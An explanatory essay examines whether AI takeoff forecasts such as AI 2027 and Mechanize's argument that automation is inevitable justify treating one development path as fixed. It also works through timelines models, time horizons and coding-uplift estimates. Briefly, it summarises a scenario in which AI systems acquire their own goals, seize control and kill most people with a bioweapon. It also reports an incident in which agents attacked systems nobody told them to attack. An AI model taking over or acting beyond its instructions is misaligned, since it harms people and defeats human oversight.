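# Whether AI takeoff forecasts that treat one development path as inevitable are justified

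## What takeoff forecasts claim, and what "inevitable" can mean

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about when it will start, how fast it will go and how it will affect the world. Some also hold that one course of development is inevitable because physics, economics or history rules out the others. Whether they are right depends partly on the evidence and partly on what they mean by "inevitable", a word people use for claims of very different strength.

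A takeoff usually starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Writers differ on how wide that range must be and which people to compare the AI with. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mostly use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list stricter standards, such as AI that at least equals the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. They discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

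Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has a sharp starting point. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. People can still be right to prepare for these stages without knowing exactly where they begin. In most takeoff stories, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

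A well-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading American company, month by month. OpenBrain trains AI agents that are especially good at AI research, and by early 2026 they make its progress in algorithms 50% faster. Early in 2027 the agents are close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals a copy of the leading model. Each system then speeds up work on the next, and within about a year the company gets from automated coding to superintelligence. Meanwhile the systems develop goals of their own. An employee leaks the warning signs to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to race on or slow down. The story has an ending for each choice. In one, the company races on, the AIs run everything by 2030, and they kill almost everyone with a biological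 weapon. In the other, it slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI, and the American systems turn out to share human aims.

The authors point out that faster researchers reach the end of the available discoveries sooner but do not get more of them. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI researchers a hundred times as fast would run into the same limits in 18 to 36 days. How far a takeoff goes therefore depends on how much is left to discover, however fast the research moves.

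### Dates, distributions, scenarios and conditions

The simplest forecast is a date, which means little unless the reader knows what event it is for. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists six events that a "timeline" may refer to. They include the first system with some particular ability, its first impact on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

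Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many years, but people want a single number. That number may be the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event will have happened. The two differ in AI forecasts because the distributions are skewed, rising steeply over the next few years and then trailing off over decades. Ord examines the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything. Its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80 percent of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

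The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers missed this distinction. When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old mode with the new model's dates and reported a delay of about three years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that such articles compared a mode with the output of a model run at its median settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, and the group has since brought its dates forward again.

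A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely because it could turn out differently. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely option for the large features and accepted unlikely details. He recalls that the exact goals the story gives its AIs had maybe a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

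Lifland also describes a problem with building a forecast from the most likely event at each point. If something wild has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include anything wild. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. The uneventful forecast is therefore probably wrong overall, even though its prediction for each month is likely to be right. This matters for talk of "the" path to superintelligence, because the most probable path may still be improbable and may look unlike most of the futures that could occur.

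The last kind is the conditional forecast, which covers only what will happen if some stated condition holds. Even the people making the forecast can lose track of the condition. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they had been unclear about theirs. Their supporting documents implied that they were allowing for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the team had assumed there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if AI goes as fast as is technically feasible. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a slightly different condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war that cut off the supply of chips would arguably violate the earlier condition but not the later one.

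### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls takeoff inevitable may mean that it will happen, that it will happen by a certain time, that it will follow a certain path, or that it will have certain effects. People often use arguments for one of these claims to support the others.

An observer in 1890 could have been certain that factories would switch to electricity, and been right, without knowing when. It was also unclear how they would get their power. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current and George Westinghouse's sold alternating current, and a factory could run its own generator or buy from a central station. The effects were even harder to foresee. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit. Across American manufacturing,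 productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite.

For AI, they similarly separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it to wide use, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. The lag may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because software spreads quickly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But even if the gap between capability and effect is short, a forecaster who leaves it out has to justify doing so.

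Many people believe that AGI will come at some point without making claims about its date, route or effects. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the first published statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. Fisher and Severini report that he thought the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The AI Futures Project's members believe that AGI and superintelligence will eventually exist but say they are highly uncertain when. Predicting that AGI will eventually come requires assuming little more than that it is possible and that people will keep trying to build it. Predicting a date also requires estimating rates of progress. Predicting the route requires ruling out the alternatives, and predicting the effects requires considering firms, governments and law.

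Each of the four also has a stronger and a weaker form. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the weak. He thinks the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that both are probable but can't be guaranteed in advance. Strictly, the word "inevitable" applies only to the strong form, though people often use it when they could defend only "likely".

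### One destination, several roads

Development is unilinear if every case passes through the same stages in the same order. It is convergent if separate cases reach similar results, possibly by different routes. It branches if cases that start out alike later develop differently, even if they eventually become similar again.

If AGI will come whichever method wins, that is a good reason to expect AGI but no reason to expect any particular route to it. Suppose there are three possible routes, with invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that researchers follow each, and that every route is certain to reach AGI. The probability of AGI is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, although the most likely route has only a 0.5 chance of being followed. If anything, the claim that AGI is inevitable fits poorly with the claim that one route is inevitable, because an outcome is most secure when it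 doesn't depend on a single route.

Forecasters do disagree in this way. Among the camps that Sarma and colleagues describe, one expects larger versions of present systems, aided by AI-assisted research, to reach AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another thinks that present methods need new ideas, modest or radical, and gives dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Both camps expect AGI, but their dates differ because they disagree about how it will be developed.

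Technical progress in general may also have more than one possible speed. Fisher and Severini compare the growth of new ideas with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles those ideas must overcome. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress stays roughly steady. Growth becomes self-reinforcing, as an intelligence explosion requires, only if ideas grow faster. Even if forecasters agreed on both the path and the speed, the effects would remain uncertain. The two endings of *AI 2027* share a history up to the committee's vote, and both contain superintelligence, but most people survive in only one of them.

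### From "if nobody slows down" to "it will happen"

A forecast that holds only if nobody slows AI down is not yet a forecast of what will happen. To turn it into one, the forecaster has to add how likely a slowdown is and what would happen in that case:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(outcome | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Here P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". Let the outcome be superintelligence by some particular year, and take some numbers purely for illustration. Say there is a 0.6 chance of it without a slowdown and 0.1 with one, and a 0.7 chance that no slowdown happens. Then

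0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45.

A reader who forgets the condition will remember the forecast as 60 percent, although the forecaster's own figures give 45 percent. If a second person accepts both technical estimates but puts the probability of a slowdown at 0.7, their forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. That is nearly half the first forecast, even though the two people disagree only about politics.

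The total changes if the outcome has no deadline. For superintelligence at any time, the invented chances might be 0.95 without a slowdown and 0.9 with one, because a ten-year pause delays the result but need not prevent it. With the first person's odds on a slowdown, the total is 0.935. A slowdown can therefore make a dated forecast much less likely to come true while barely changing the chance that superintelligence comes eventually, unless the slowdown is permanent. An argument that superintelligence will come eventually is therefore not enough to show that it will come by 2028, though both claims may be described as "inevitable".

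The same forecast can also make a slowdown more or less likely, depending on who reads it. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to get there first. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, published their early dates with a plea to pause or pace development. Decision-makers need forecasts that show how their actions would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues ask for such forecasts, arguing that an official who is told only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

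People disagree about whether development follows one inevitable path. The founders of the AI start-up Mechanize hold that physics and incentives fix the path. The AI Futures Project holds that forecasters can identify one central path, on stated conditions. The philosopher Karl Popper denied that history follows laws that would let anyone predict its course, and many anthropologists reject the idea that all societies pass through the same stages. Many historians and sociologists of technology, and some economists, hold that societies shape which path they take.

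## The view that the path is fixed by physics and incentives

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can really choose between building AI agents that do whole jobs by themselves and building tools that help people do those jobs. Many people hope that society will choose the tools, but the three think that agents able to replace workers are so much more useful that someone is bound to build them. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up the automation of work.

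They make a similar claim about technology in general. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. People can delay the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor. They argue that physical limits determine what works and economic incentives push people towards it, so humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order ...", whatever anyone decides now. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AGI will come, because it includes the route as well.

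### The argument in six steps

Barnett and colleagues argue from the history of technology to the future of AI. Put in order, their steps are these:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric light before people could generate electricity. Historians can check such cases, though part of the claim is simple logic. It supports a claim about the route, namely that some things must come before others.
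2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible. This is an empirical claim, and the main evidence is that separate inventors have often made the same invention at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues add a case from AI. From the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, they infer that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If the claim is right it helps with dates, but only for someone who knows when the prerequisites will be ready.
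3. Separate societies arrive at similar technologies. This too is empirical, and it rests largely on likenesses between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. The likenesses suggest that certain results will come wherever people face the same problems. The conclusion, if true, would settle much of the route too.
4. People cannot refuse a technology that offers large and quick advantages. This is another empirical claim. It supports the view that such a technology will come eventually, but it gives no date, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay it.
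5. Full automation is a technology of this kind. Here the argument turns from history to prediction. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms with no workers at all. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every job, and that a country that turned AI down would quickly fall far behind the rest.
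6. Full automation will therefore come. AI will help workers in the short run and replace them in the long run.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot refuse such a technology. Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions, nuclear power in the United States and human cloning. They reply that coal, gas and dams can replace nuclear plants at nearly the same cost, and that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a real advantage. These distinctions are sensible, and they narrow the claim to something more plausible than "people build whatever they can", but they also make it harder to test. If people did give up some valuable technology, a defender could say afterwards that its advantages had been too small or too slow. Preventing this would require stating beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be, and Barnett and colleagues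 give no figure.

Dependencies between inventions constrain the order of development less than they seem to. Suppose that lenses must come before telescopes and generators before electric light, and that nothing else limits when the four appear. Six of the 24 conceivable orders are then still possible. Barnett and colleagues' claim of "roughly the same order" also requires every invention to arrive about as soon as it can. Even then, people's earlier choices about what to work on partly determine when an invention becomes possible.

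The robot example explains why a business would prefer full automation once the machines were good and cheap enough, but not when they will be. It also leaves open what happens to jobs where customers insist on a person or the law requires one, although the phrase "virtually every job" allows for some such exceptions.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Vernor Vinge's 1983 statement that the singularity was inevitable concerned only technology. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave a fuller argument with three mechanisms. Fisher and Severini note that the last, competition, was new.

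The first mechanism is accelerating progress. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely because of that trend, Vinge expected machines or enhanced humans to exceed human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The second mechanism is the intelligence explosion, an idea Vinge took from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better machine. Vinge compared this with the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans in the same way.

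On this view, competition explains why nobody would halt development. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it.

The three mechanisms are used to support different claims: the hardware trend to predict when advanced AI will arrive, the intelligence explosion to predict how fast progress will be after that, and competition to argue that it will be built at all. One of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this doesn't refute his reasoning about machines that design machines.

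Vinge was also less committed to a single route than the word "inevitable" suggests. He named four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Having several routes made him more confident in the result. He thought enhancing human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building AI from nothing. He seems to have been wrong about this, since AI has advanced much further than human enhancement.

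Vinge's best-known sentence on the subject is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He accepted that it might not. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of the time might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Progress in hardware might then level off early in the twenty-first century, and the Singularity would never happen. Vinge also thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, but he doubted that safety rules built into the machines would last. In his account, competition makes the Singularity hard to steer as well as hard to stop, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would favour machines without them.

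Nick Bostrom put the general idea more cautiously in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), calling it the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom reasons that neglect rarely lasts forever. Even if nobody funds a line of research, progress elsewhere may open an indirect way to the same capability, or make the direct way so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

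Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people never manage to develop it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science in general continues. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence that allowed other research to continue would be an example. Such a ban would not violate the conjecture's condition, which concerns research as a whole. That condition fails if, for example, humanity dies out or civilisation permanently collapses before the work is complete.

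This makes the conjecture much weaker than a prediction that superintelligence will come. The prediction also requires that superintelligence is possible and that research continues for long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone treats these two assumptions as independent, gives each a probability of 0.9, and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.9 of holding for superintelligence if both are true. The argument then supports a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is high, but few people would call an outcome with that probability inevitable.

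The conjecture also does not specify when or in what order capabilities will be developed. Bostrom says that funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that someone who accepts the general importance of technology may still think the Industrial Revolution might never have happened. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture might show that people will one day be able to build machines that can do every job, but Barnett and colleagues predict that employers will use those machines for virtually all jobs. To support that prediction, they need their argument about competition.

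### Stopping, slowing and steering

Fisher and Severini discuss similar claims by two leaders of AI companies. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", extending the exponential growth long seen in computer chips to technology in general. He called the resulting future "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a longer case in the book *The Coming Wave* (2023). According to Fisher and Severini, Suleyman alternates between treating exponential growth as a property of technology itself and attributing it to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters because governments can change costs and incentives but could not change an inherent property of technology.

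People may be able to steer AI even if nobody can stop it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point by comparing AI to a bus. He calls progress in the underlying technology "inexorable" but says people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose, and the details of how AI reaches society. Barnett and colleagues would agree with him about where the technology is heading, but they think the order is roughly settled.

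In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei takes a harder line, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped. He thinks powerful AI probably became inevitable when humans invented the transistor, or perhaps even when they learned to control fire. He sees room only for a slight moderation, in which democracies deny advanced chips to their rivals and use the resulting lead, perhaps a few years, to build more carefully.

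In the same essay, Amodei denies that disaster is inevitable. He says people who are sure that powerful AI systems will try to seize control mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. A critic could make the same objection to the argument that incentives make powerful AI itself inevitable. Amodei also points to a decade of steady improvement as developers added computing power. That trend is evidence that progress will continue if developers keep adding computing power, but it is little evidence of whether governments could make them stop.

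By September, Amodei wanted companies to improve their models less quickly so that safety work could keep up, as he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI was now helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier".

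Amodei may not regard pacing as the substantial slowing he ruled out in January, since he expects progress to still seem fast. He also has not given up the claim that AI is unstoppable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a pause were infeasible, nobody would need to argue that it was undesirable. And if the people best placed to arrange a pause don't want one, the lack of a pause so far is only weak evidence that it is infeasible.

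### A fixed destination and an uncertain date

Someone can think that full automation is inevitable without thinking that it is close. One example is Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's three founders and now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a Dwarkesh Patel podcast with Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

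Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over what they call a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AI systems find better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. This produces better AI systems, which then find further improvements. For this to matter as much as Kokotajlo expects, the loop has to run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

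Erdil is therefore unsure about the route as well as the date. He thinks a sudden explosion in software is possible, but a slower process in which computing power and data also have to grow is more likely. Barnett and colleagues could reply that these are the same technologies arriving "in roughly the same way". They may be right on the scale of centuries, but the two routes would be very different for people living through them over a career or a presidential term.

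The founders have never agreed on a timetable. When Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at the research group Epoch AI, it recorded a discussion between them because their dates for important milestones differed by factors of two or three. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said the automation of everything people can do remotely was about 30 years away, while Tamay Besiroglu suggested subtracting five years, or 20 percent. Full automation by 2040 is much sooner, even though it includes physical work. Erdil's forecast has thus moved by well over a decade in less than two years, without requiring any change to the argument that automation is inevitable.

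### From delay to haste, and from inevitable to good

Barnett and colleagues write that people can delay a technology but not prevent it. They also write that people can choose only "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave others to start it. These claims conflict, because if people can delay automation, they have at least three options: to speed it up, leave it alone, or slow it down.

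The third option is missing because "we" shifts between a single start-up and humanity as a whole. A single start-up may well face the choice they describe. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, other companies would carry on, and its founders would have given up their influence for very little delay. But if humanity as a whole stopped, nobody else would carry on the work. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a group of governments that together control the supply of advanced chips. Similarly, the argument from competition shows that a country loses by refusing AI alone, but not that countries could not agree to go slower together. Amodei's reply in January, that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce such an agreement, at least addresses that possibility.

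Delaying and hastening a technology both only move its date. If delay hardly counts as a choice about the future because it is temporary, as a defender might argue, the same is true of hastening. Yet Barnett and colleagues clearly think hastening is worthwhile, since they close by asking readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable" and mention that they are hiring software engineers.

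Delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that agents able to run a company would arrive in 2030 and a reliable way of supervising them in 2033. If governments delay the agents by five years without slowing research on supervision, the supervision method will arrive first. This change would be too small to see on a chart of human history, and "roughly the same order" would still be true, but for people living at the time it might determine whether the agents did what they were told.

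Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is good because its benefits will probably far outweigh its downsides, not merely because it is inevitable. Inevitability alone would be a bad argument, since death is also inevitable and few people take that as a reason to hurry. They expect great material abundance, much longer lives for billions of people now living, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They describe these benefits at some length but do not go through the downsides. For example, they do not discuss what people will live on without wages, who will own the machines, or whether anyone will be able to control them. The answers don't follow from the six steps either, because physics and competition might determine which machines people build without determining who gains from them.

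Their reason also depends on timing. A cure that arrives in 2040 will save people for whom the same cure in 2070 would come too late, and this is the best argument for haste. But anyone who expects early automation to go badly has just as strong a reason to delay it, and both sides can accept that it will come eventually.

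## The view that one central path can be forecast, on conditions

The AI Futures Project makes a weaker claim than Mechanize's founders. Its members think one course of development is more likely than the others, and that they can describe it in enough detail for events to prove them wrong. They do not think physics or competition guarantees this course, and they want governments to prevent it.

Besides its path from automated coding to superintelligence, *AI 2027* makes many smaller predictions that can be checked against events. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. From January 2027, the leading American model keeps learning instead of staying fixed after training. The story moves faster than its authors expected real events to move. Lifland, one of them, expected a lag of several years, with a median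 in the early 2030s.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Kokotajlo explains how a single detailed path can be useful. A forecaster writes down a concrete course of events and later checks whether the world is following it. If so, the forecaster measures the pace and adjusts the remaining dates to match. This is a good argument for detail, because someone who predicts only "rapid progress" can never find out that they predicted the wrong path.

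### How the AI Futures Model works

A story cannot show how its dates depend on its assumptions, so the group also builds mathematical models. It published the current one, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025, and anyone can change the model's settings on its website.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company finds an algorithm that reaches the same ability with a third of the computing power, its effective compute triples without any new chips. If it also quadruples the computing power, its effective compute rises twelvefold. The group converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the group put the frontier at 161 points and its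 growth at 15 points a year.

As effective compute grows, AI first automates coding. AI agents add to the work of human engineers, so a company can build and test ideas faster. Next, AI automates research judgement, which the group calls "research taste". This is the ability to pick the experiments worth running and learn the right things from them. Lifland estimates that the best researchers' judgement is worth about four times a median researcher's. Better code and experiments make the AI software more efficient, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI better at both coding and judgement. If each round speeds up the next by enough, the result is an intelligence explosion.

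The loop can slow because experiments need computing power, and extra AI researchers may have to wait for chips. The loop can also slow because a company must train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm. When the group added this delay to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. The forecasting model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would speed up a takeoff. It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the dates slightly later.

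### Time horizons and the dispute about curves

To forecast a date with the model, the group has to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder and defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model originally relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's original study combined three sets of tasks, which ranged in difficulty from single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress over eight hours. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half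 the time, or 80 percent of the time in a stricter version. Forecasters plot the horizons of successive AI models and extend the line.

They then need to know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, which nobody knows. In December 2025 Kokotajlo estimated three years of human work and Lifland about 125 years. If horizons doubled every 5.5 months, their median estimate at the time, getting from three years to 125 would take log₂(125/3) ≈ 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years. Their choice of required horizon could therefore matter as much as anything METR measured.

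The group expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially, which means faster than steady doubling. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so if AI will get there on some date, the curve must reach infinity by then. To see how this could happen, suppose an AI starts a task 8 points ahead of a person, whose work then improves by 2 points an hour while the AI's improves by 1. The person catches up after 8/(2 − 1) = 8 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI's rate rises to 1.5 points an hour, its horizon is 16 hours, and at 1.9 points it is 80 hours. At 2 points the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite.

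A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's December post thought this unrealistic because people and machines both get less out of each extra hour on a problem, and any finite system has some limit. Chess engines overtook people long ago, yet their ratings are still finite and keep rising at about the same rate. AI could likewise overtake human programmers with ordinary exponential growth.

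The blogger titotal had already criticised the timeline model published with *AI 2027*. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years whether today's AI can do an hour of work or only a second. titotal also argued that there was little evidence for the model's parameters and that at least six other stories fitted the same data.

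Lifland agreed with some of this criticism and promised changes. The group replied that the criticisms did not overturn its core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and it challenged others to produce a better forecast. It first said that the changes would not move its median much, then added that they might move it significantly. The reply is partly fair, since a bad curve doesn't make an early date impossible. But calling a path a "serious possibility" is a much weaker claim than calling it the central path, since several other paths could be serious possibilities on the same evidence.

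### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group itself thought time horizons had huge weaknesses, and it added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

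| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift required | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |

The group prefers this method because the dates change little with the final speedup required. Raising that requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The starting speedup matters much more, and nobody has measured it well. METR (2026) tried to by comparing developers who worked with and without AI, and estimated a speedup between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. It had also cut their pay from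 $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. The group lengthened the figure to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x answer, was unusually strong for its date. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

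One reader of the August update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the coding instantly and engineers do the rest at their old speed. The uplift is 1/0.05 = 20x, but the company still can't finish its software without the engineers. In the full model, the group avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The group thinks it unrealistic that some important tasks would always remain beyond AI. That seems right in the long run, but it doesn't show that AI will master the last few tasks on schedule.

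The other new method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The group guesses how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then extends the curve to that figure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

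All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same person chose the parameters for each method. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

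### What the condition does to the claim

In August the group made its forecast conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This largely answers the accusation that the group treats takeoff as inevitable, because a forecast that assumes this pace cannot show that AI will actually advance that fast. The group considers such a forecast more informative than one that also guesses how much governments will slow AI down.

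The group also uses the model to work out what governments could change. It added the training-run simulation for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for a slower and safer course, and can now estimate how long a policy that cuts computing power would delay each milestone. Barnett and colleagues would see little value in these estimates, because they think delay makes no difference in the end.

Even at full speed, the authors do not regard the outcome as certain. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* charts them, had these 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles:

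| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead's own version of the model gave a nearly 90 percent chance by 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80 percent.

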